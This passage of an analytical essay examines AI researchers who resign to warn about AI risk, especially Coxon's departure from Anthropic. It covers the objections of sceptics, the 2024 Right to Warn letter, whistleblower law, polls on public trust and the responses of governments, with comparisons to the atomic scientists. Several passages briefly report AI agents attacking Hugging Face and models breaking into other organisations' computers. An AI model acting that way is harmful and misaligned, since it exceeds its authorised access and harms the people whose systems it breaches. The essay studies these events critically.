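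Robinson's claims fall between these two kinds. A member of OpenAI's safety team could see whether the company works by trial and error, and the attack on Hugging Face gives outsiders some evidence that it does. It is harder to know whether a nuclear plant's methods would work for AI, because nuclear engineers know what accident they are trying to prevent, while nobody has seen an AI system escape control for good. Robinson's expertise does not settle that question, but engineers from other dangerous industries could help settle it.

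### The sceptics' objections

The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, called Coxon's resignation "an op" (a planned operation to influence the public). It argued that a junior employee who had been at Anthropic for a few months could hardly be a whistleblower and must have arrived intending to quit, and that he had no impressive technical background. But Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026) reports that he studied mathematics at Trinity College, Cambridge, and had won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He also could have waited two more months and taken the shares if he had planned a stunt from the start.

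His four months at Anthropic do limit some of what he can tell us. He had time to learn what his colleagues feared, but not to see how the company's promises would hold up over several years of competition. Zarkesh, who spent nearly two years there, could better describe how its attitude to the race had changed.

The Daily Wire has a stronger case when it complains that Coxon never explains how AI could go from hacking a website to destroying humanity. He wrote in his posts that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power and resources, but not how that would lead to extinction. A listener should treat that part of his warning as a report of what AI researchers believe and look elsewhere for the argument.

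The site also noted that officers of three advocacy groups reposted Coxon's announcement within 15 minutes, and that Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, helps fund all three. Coxon denied coordinating his resignation with anyone. The Wall Street Journal had published an article shortly before his post, so he had clearly planned some of the publicity. But people who campaign about AI risk would probably repost such a message quickly anyway, and Tallinn funds many groups in a small field. Even if they had all planned it together, what Coxon said about his colleagues could still be true.

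Another objection is that warning has become a career. Kokotajlo runs an organisation that forecasts dangerous AI, Coxon hopes to work for a non-profit, and Hinton is now at least as well known for his fears as for his research. Such work does not make up for the money leavers give up, since no non-profit could match the shares that Anthropic's employees held on the day of the listing. Fame might, but Coxon could not have counted on 100 million views from an account he had hardly used. The objection is stronger against what leavers say later. A resignation shows what they believed when they gave up the money. Afterwards, their new audiences and jobs depend on the danger being real, and they lose little by repeating the warning.

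Reich suggested that Coxon would have more moral credibility without the OpenAI shares. That may be true, but moral credibility is separate from credibility about the danger. A ban on self-improving AI would probably make the shares worth less, so while Coxon meant to keep them, he was arguing against his own financial interest. Critics who think alarm raises the value of AI companies would say he was arguing in favor of it. His promise to donate the money reduces the conflict of interest either way, but it is weak evidence of sincerity because he made it after people had laughed at him.

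All four were once willing to work for the companies they criticise or fear, and Hinton had helped to invent the methods those companies use. Critics can fairly ask why their judgement should be better now. Hinton's change of mind is part of the evidence, because it followed what he saw the models of 2023 do. Kokotajlo published worried forecasts about AI before he joined OpenAI, so we can learn little about what he saw there from his fear of the technology, and more from his loss of confidence in the company. Coxon told the New York Times, in an article reprinted by The Irish Times, that his decision was "mostly a gradual emotional thing" until something snapped, so it is hard to say which evidence, if any, changed his mind.

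### What leaving costs the warning

Someone who resigns can speak more freely but no longer learns what is happening inside the company. Hinton has no inside knowledge of any Google model since 2023, and Kokotajlo left OpenAI before it released any of the models that people now argue about. Coxon's knowledge is more recent but is also becoming outdated. At Stanford he said that the leading companies only pay lip service to slowing down, to keep their employees from leaving in large numbers. Three weeks later Anthropic announced that it was delaying the training of its next model. He may still be right about the motive, but he could no longer check by asking a colleague.

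Leaving also changes the company. If 30 of 100 researchers are seriously worried and 10 of them resign, the worried share of the remaining researchers falls from 30% to about 22%, and the company may replace those who left with people who are less concerned. Hirschman described this problem, and it seems to trouble Coxon, who told Reich that he was not sure he had been right to leave, that he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research, and that he might even go back.

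His remark about lip service suggests another drawback to resigning. If companies slow down partly to keep their staff, worried employees have power over them only while they can still threaten to leave. OpenAI's employees showed that power in November 2023, when more than 700 of about 770 threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman, whom it had just dismissed. He was back within days. The employees were defending their chief executive, and to some extent the value of their shares, rather than warning about AI. Still, no individual resignation over safety has had nearly as much effect on an AI company.

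Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Coxon resigned. According to The Irish Times, the group wants to help workers act together to hold their companies to their safety commitments, and Mishkin urged those who stayed to ask how to use their "leverage in staying". Coxon had made a similar appeal. In Yeniçağ's translation of his posts, he asks researchers at AI companies whether they should keep their heads down or use the moment to demand different conditions.

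### Warning without leaving

The best-known attempt to make such warnings easier is *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024), an open letter published on 4 June 2024. The signatories wrote that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems that they don't have to share, and that confidentiality agreements stop employees from telling anyone except the companies themselves. Eleven of the thirteen signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed the letter.

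Six of the eight former employees who signed gave their names, but only one of the five current employees did, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The other four, all at OpenAI, stayed anonymous. Thirteen people are too few to prove much, but this is what we would expect if employees feared retaliation, as some of the signatories said they did. Anonymity protected them, but it also kept readers from judging what they were in a position to know. An anonymous signature would not count as a protest by Weisband and Franck's definition.

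The signatories asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. Companies should not forbid criticism over risks, or punish it by withholding money or shares that people have earned.
2. They should provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They should let current and former employees raise concerns publicly as well, as long as trade secrets are protected.
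4. They should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The letter's demands were precise, but critics can call its warnings vague, since the dangers it lists run from inequality to human extinction and it contains no specific accusation against any company. People bound by confidentiality could not easily have given details. The letter is best read as evidence about how freely employees can speak, and it adds very little to what we know about the size of the danger.

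In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed another letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Nolan reports that they included senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and that they called for tools to deliberately slow the automated development of AI. Such tools would let companies and governments slow down later, so people who disagreed about whether to slow down now could sign together. A company can hardly punish hundreds of its own staff at once, so each signer risked little. The number of signers is more informative than any one signature, because they were asking for something that could reduce the value of their own shares. They were still a minority, since Anthropic alone had 5,300 employees by November.

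Coxon's resignation made speaking out easier still. The Irish Times reports that one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that it was "what we've all been saying". Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns for regulation, said that people had long kept quiet for fear of seeming too extreme. But people risked less the later they spoke, so the statements that followed Coxon's are better evidence of how common the fear is than of how strongly each person holds it.

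Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, also collected testimonies about AI risk that September. Such a collection can make it harder to dismiss one speaker as an eccentric, but it doesn't show what share of researchers agree, because people who aren't worried have little reason to testify.

Companies can also get used to hearing objections. Hirschman noticed that President Johnson's White House gave officials who doubted the Vietnam War a recognised role as dissenters. The role eased their consciences and made their objections predictable enough to ignore. Something similar could happen to safety researchers whose employer is proud of their candour. It is to Anthropic's credit that Hubinger can say it has no plan for aligning superintelligence, but his saying so does not by itself oblige the company to change anything.

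### What the law protects in December 2026

Ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal activity, such as fraud or a toxic spill. No rule forbids a company to train a model that its own researchers think has a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe, so a researcher who reports it may have no protection. The signatories of the 2024 letter made this point about risks that governments had not yet regulated. There are exceptions, such as New York's law, which protects employees who tell a supervisor or a public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the activity causing it is legal.

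California addressed the problem in SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law forbids developers of the most advanced models to punish certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if no one has broken a law. It also protects reports that a developer has violated SB 53. The largest developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel and update them on what happens to their reports. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue.

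SB 53's protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. Contractors don't qualify, and a researcher who trains models, as Coxon did, might not either. The employee must report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with power over her or over the problem. The law does not protect her for telling a journalist or posting on social media, so it would not have covered Coxon's announcement even if he had held a safety job. Nor does it cover Hubinger's posts, for which he depends on Anthropic's tolerance.

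Other states have begun to act. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the AI Safety Measures Act, which he says protects workers who report concerns, according to The Daily Wire. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect current and former workers, including contractors, who report serious dangers from AI or violations of law, but Congress has apparently not passed it. For now, the main federal protection comes from securities law. Since Anthropic's shares began trading, this law has protected its employees from retaliation if they report that the company has misled investors about its safety work and reasonably believe it has. It does not protect them for reporting a danger that the company has described accurately while carrying on with the work.

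The European Union's rules are broader in some ways. Since August 2026 its whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The directive protects former workers and contractors as well as employees. It also protects people who go public if they first reported the problem and nobody acted, or if they have good reason to think the danger to the public is imminent. The report must still concern a breach, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so neglecting the risk of a catastrophe could be a breach. An engineer working in San Francisco for an American company would probably find it hard to rely on these rules.

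SB 53 requires the largest companies to have an anonymous internal reporting channel, which meets part of the second of the four demands made in 2024. It does not provide the protection sought in the fourth, for a safety researcher who publishes confidential evidence after her managers and the attorney general have ignored it. It also does not protect her if she takes that evidence to an independent organisation, although the signatories wanted this protection too. An Anthropic researcher can now find METR's evaluators in her own office, but SB 53 does not list them among the people she may safely tell.

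## What the warnings have changed, for the bomb and for AI

A researcher who can safely warn about AI still needs people to believe her and someone with the power to act on the warning. Opinion polls give some idea of whom Americans trust about AI. The effect of the warnings of September 2026 is harder to judge, because they came two months after AI agents had attacked a real company and most Americans already wanted stricter rules.

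### Whom the public trusts

Anthropic (2026), an interested party, published the largest poll, a YouGov survey of nearly 52,000 people in which AI companies came last among the institutions tested. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published another, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The question about trust in government comes from CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), and the question about company leaders comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which appeared three weeks after Coxon resigned.

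| Poll | Date and sample | Question (paraphrased) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 29 September to 5 October 2025; 2,000 adults | Whom do you trust most for guidance on AI safety? | University researchers and international bodies came top; one in five trusted nobody |
| Anthropic | 1 November to 11 December 2025; 51,993 people aged 16 and over | Whom do you trust to decide how AI is developed and used? | Independent experts 43%, federal government 20%, international bodies 20%, state and local government 19%, AI companies 15% |
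| CBS News | 13 to 15 May 2026; 2,064 adults | Will US government policy make sure AI is used appropriately? | Two-thirds said certainly or probably not |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026; national poll of adults | How much do you trust the leaders of AI companies? | A lot or some 24%; not so much or none 74% |

Anthropic's result is unflattering to AI companies, which makes it easier to believe, though Anthropic also used the survey to promote its own policy proposals. More respondents trusted independent experts than any other group, but still fewer than half did. That category could include a university professor, a METR evaluator or a former employee, and none of these results gives a separate figure for people like Coxon.

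Trust in scientists also varies with politics. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), based on a survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025, reports that Democrats and Republicans differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, although AI itself is not a polarised issue.

People can believe a warning without trusting the person who gives it to make decisions. A voter might believe Amodei when he says that AI could be catastrophic, and conclude that he should not control it. Quinnipiac asked about trust in general, so the 74% who had little or no trust may include people who believed the warnings. In the CBS News poll, large majorities thought companies were encouraging people to use AI to gain power and replace workers. Someone who suspects those motives has more reason to doubt a chief executive's reassurances than his warnings.

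### Experiments with warnings

Researchers could measure how much the speaker matters by showing people the same warning attributed to a chief executive, a former employee or a professor. The closest experiment here, in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), changed the argument along with the speaker. It randomly assigned AI experts one of four passages. Three were by the academic Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article that avoided the subject of extinction. Joy wrote mainly about other technologies and Aschenbrenner told a vivid story about the near future, so any differences in readers' responses might not be due to the author.

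Other studies show that a warning can change people's minds, at least for an hour. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) questioned 815 Americans before and after they read articles about AI. The 97 who read about catastrophic risks, including a passage comparing AI's power to that of nuclear weapons, changed their views substantially. The rest read neutral articles, and whether these described AI in human terms made little difference.

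*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a larger shift in an audience at Harvard University that heard a talk and a two-sided conversation. The audience's median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. People who already knew the subject well changed their estimates least. An audience that starts at 50% is not typical of the public, and the survey had no second speaker for comparison.

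Changing someone's estimate of a danger may not lead them to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI risk on 1,063 people and found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilise them in every demographic group. Risks to jobs and children had the most.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports how focus groups reacted to messages about AI in July and August 2026. The most persuasive case for safety rules began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then moved to the July attack involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, and finally to future catastrophe. It worked with both liberal and conservative men and women. The last session took place on 20 August, so the attack was already helping to persuade people nearly three weeks before Coxon resigned.

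### More attention, much the same opinions

Coxon's resignation post had over 100 million views within days. Fortune (2026) compares this with two earlier resignations. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, drew 6.1 million views in May 2024 when he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, and his warning that "the world is in peril" drew about a million views in 48 hours.

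Leike was much more senior than Coxon, so rank cannot explain the difference. Between Sharma's post and Coxon's, OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. PBS reported Coxon's resignation together with these incidents. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* also records nationwide protests against data centres in July. But Coxon wrote more bluntly than Sharma, and view counts on social media are erratic, so nobody can say how much the summer's events added to his audience.

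Opinion of AI moved much less than attention to it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. If the August sample was about the same size, chance alone could produce a three-point rise. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

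Many people already wanted restrictions on AI before the September warnings. In autumn 2025, nearly three-quarters of respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey favoured slow, heavily regulated development. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports that two-thirds of 1,330 adults surveyed in February and March 2026 thought the government had done too little about AI. The September warnings probably made people pay more attention to the danger, more than they persuaded people that it existed.

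The polls also differ on how much restraint people want. Just under two-thirds of respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey supported an immediate pause until companies could prove AI safe. When Quinnipiac made people choose one of four options, 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% preferred to slow down. Respondents to the first survey could support several approaches, so its figure is a poor guide to which one they would choose.

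### What governments did

President Trump resisted a slowdown in AI development because he feared China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In the poll, 64% of respondents thought AI was developing too fast and 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on AI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit noted in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) that it is not legally enforceable. Nvidia would lose a great deal from a real slowdown, but it had little to fear from audits and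 committees. The accord may have had some effect, since OpenAI later linked its November agreements with outside evaluators to it.

China agreed to talk with the United States about AI. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Reuters. The Chinese government used a plainer name, the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The agreement did not set any limits, though talks could eventually lead to some.

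The House of Representatives was in recess until November. The Straits Times reports that left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Trump ally Steve Bannon had both called for federal action. By early December, Congress had apparently passed no law limiting how fast companies may develop AI.

The government had acted much faster in June. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that the government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release on 9 June. That order, which came three months before Coxon resigned, bound the company in a way the September accord did not.

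### Which warning had which effect

The dates allow a rough division between the July attack, the resignations and the executives' statements.

| Period in 2026 | What the public had heard | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July to 7 September | The attack on Hugging Face, then Anthropic's own incidents | OpenAI paused some training; campaigners tested messages about the attack |
| 8 to 11 September | Coxon's resignation as well | Over 100 million views; colleagues spoke out; AI staff formed a coalition |
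| From 12 September | Amodei's call for a slowdown and Altman's agreement as well | A small rise in negative opinion; US-China dialogue; White House accord |

Amodei's essay cannot have caused what happened in the second period, because he had not yet published it. The surge of attention and the statements by Coxon's colleagues were mainly responses to Coxon, though he was speaking to people who already knew about the attack. From 12 September, the causes are impossible to separate. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents had followed the news that companies were calling for a slowdown, but most of them had probably heard about Coxon too.

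The accord needed the executives' signatures. It is unclear whether they would have signed without the resignations. Amodei's essay appeared four days after Coxon's post, but he may have started writing it before the post. His argument relied on the July attack.

Axios acknowledged the charge that companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations, but said its reporters had been talking to dozens of insiders for months and found them "increasingly spooked". Those private conversations were better evidence of sincerity than a single viral post. Axios also observed that the companies were going "full speed ahead" while asking for regulation.

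### Two lessons from the same bomb

The atomic scientists' warnings helped win civilian control of atomic energy in 1946, but they didn't stop the bombing of Japan, and they delayed the hydrogen bomb by only a few months. If the two cases are alike, people who warn about AI might expect no more success.

People draw opposite policies from the comparison between AI and the atomic bomb. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that some want an international agency for AI like the one for atomic energy. But in 2024 a commission advising Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to advanced AI, and in 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons thinks nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course, and wants to give the government time to deal with the threats. Anyone who warns that AI is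 the new atomic bomb should therefore expect some listeners to conclude that their country must build it first.

### A government's bomb and companies' AI

Oppenheimer could gain fame from his warnings, but they could not raise a company's share price, so listeners had one less reason to doubt him than they have to doubt Amodei.

An essay on Common Dreams, a progressive news site, argues that people overstate this difference. It acknowledges the money involved, putting the first-day wealth of Anthropic's founders and employees at $433 billion, more than the poorest third of Americans own. But it argues that science has never been independent of the society that pays for it, and cites the historian Peter Kuznick on scientists who had learned this by the 1930s. It also plays down a second difference, the belief of some AI enthusiasts that machines should succeed humanity. It concludes from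 the Manhattan Project that scientists have considerable influence and a correspondingly large responsibility.

The essay is persuasive about responsibility. Most of the scientists at Los Alamos kept working after the German threat had gone, even though they had no shares in the project, so taking away the profits would not necessarily make AI researchers stop. But profit still affects credibility, because it gives listeners a reason to distrust AI researchers that they would not have had with salaried physicists.

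Scientists warning about the bomb had to persuade one government, while those warning about AI have to persuade several companies. In 1945 Stimson saved Kyoto by persuading Truman, but someone who convinces Amodei at Anthropic today has not convinced OpenAI or Google. However, staff, customers, investors and courts can all put pressure on these companies, and Szilard had no such allies while the bomb project was secret.

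### Proof and forecast

After Hiroshima, nobody could dismiss the scientists' account of the bomb as fantasy. AI researchers who fear human extinction are more like Franck's group in June 1945, which was asking officials to worry about a weapon nobody had yet exploded. The AI researchers' central claim is rightly harder to believe because the danger has not been demonstrated.

The difference is smaller than it looks, though. Hiroshima proved what one bomb does to a city. The signatories of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto feared in 1955 that an arms race would end in a war that destroyed humanity, which Hiroshima did not prove and which is still a forecast.

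People who warn about AI can point to the July attack, which killed nobody and is only modest evidence about extinction. But the attack seems to help people take the subject seriously, since Engagious' most persuasive message mentioned it before any future catastrophe. A demonstration as complete as Hiroshima would convince nearly everyone, but it would come too late to prevent extinction.

### Secrecy law, contracts and shares

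An atomic scientist who revealed too much risked prison and, after 1946, possibly execution, while an AI researcher who does so risks a lawsuit, her job and perhaps her shares. Because the penalty is lighter, more people can speak, and the public can infer slightly more from the silence of the others. In 1945 the public could infer nothing from a Los Alamos physicist's silence, because it did not know that Los Alamos existed.

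Contracts also let people see what a warner has given up. Rotblat had to hide his reason for leaving, whereas Coxon could tell Mills within a day what he had given up by leaving. A resignation therefore works better as a costly signal in AI than it did under wartime secrecy, and it reaches far more people than Szilard's petition did.

But money can keep people quiet even when no one threatens them. An employee with millions of dollars in shares may decide that now is a bad time to speak, and may not notice that the shares influenced her decision.

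### The power to withhold

Posner likens today's AI engineers to the powerless scientists of the Manhattan Project, who saw science moving faster than society could set limits on it. This describes Coxon well but does not describe Altman or Amodei. Oppenheimer could advise the government not to build a hydrogen bomb but could not stop it from getting one, whereas the head of an AI company can decide not to train a model, or not to sell it.

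Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. She writes that one company head's decisions could also harm millions, although later and through other people's misuse of what the company releases. She finds the nuclear analogy helpful in this respect because it draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility.

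An executive's power to act on his own warning makes it more influential, but also somewhat harder to believe, because people can ask why he doesn't act. Oppenheimer could not have cancelled the hydrogen bomb in 1949, so nobody could reasonably have asked him why he didn't.

In *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, Torenberg (2026) questions whether a company should have such power. He was writing for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz about Anthropic's dispute with the American military over the use of its models. He imagines that in 1945 a private company called McBombalds, run by Oppenheimer, has built the bomb. Truman wants to buy two and end the war without invading Japan. The company offers him a demonstration in an uninhabited place, or a bomb that disarms itself near any population centre. It keeps its own arsenal and can turn that safeguard off.

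Torenberg admits that it isn't obvious what Truman should do, and he doesn't claim that the government will always use a technology well. But he argues that if AI is as powerful as Amodei believes, people who object to the government controlling its military use must explain why someone else deserves that power.

The challenge is fair, and it is strongest in the case of a private arsenal, because a company that could use a weapon it denied to an elected government would be intolerable. But much of what AI companies withhold is less like this. A company that declines to sell a product, or delays making one, leaves the government free to buy elsewhere or change the law. Similarly, Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project left Roosevelt free to continue it. Government control also does not guarantee that a warning will reach the person who decides. Stimson may never have read the Franck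 Report, which proposed a demonstration similar to the one McBombalds proposes.

Torenberg's argument also bears on whether Amodei is sincere. Torenberg argues from Amodei's warning that the government has a claim to control the technology. An executive who compares his product to a nuclear weapon gives officials a reason to take decisions about it away from him. If he foresees this, his warning goes partly against his own interest, which people who see the alarm as only advertising tend to overlook.

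### The rival

The atomic scientists and the AI companies both said they had to build the technology because someone worse might build it first. AI companies have better evidence of a rival than the atomic scientists had of a German bomb, since anyone can buy the rival's models. But the German threat ended, while a company that builds AI because others are careless will probably always find someone careless enough, so it may always have a reason to continue.

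A rival also gives governments a reason to set a warning aside even when they believe it. Truman went ahead with the hydrogen bomb because the Russians could build one too, and Trump now makes a similar argument about China. The public seems less persuaded. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% said the opposite. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she didn't understand the reasoning "they're doing it, so we have to do it".

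An agreement with the rival would greatly weaken the argument, but only if each side could check that the other was complying. A bomb test can scatter debris that outsiders can analyse, as Rotblat did after the Bravo test. Satellites can photograph a large data centre, but the pictures do not show what anyone is training inside it.
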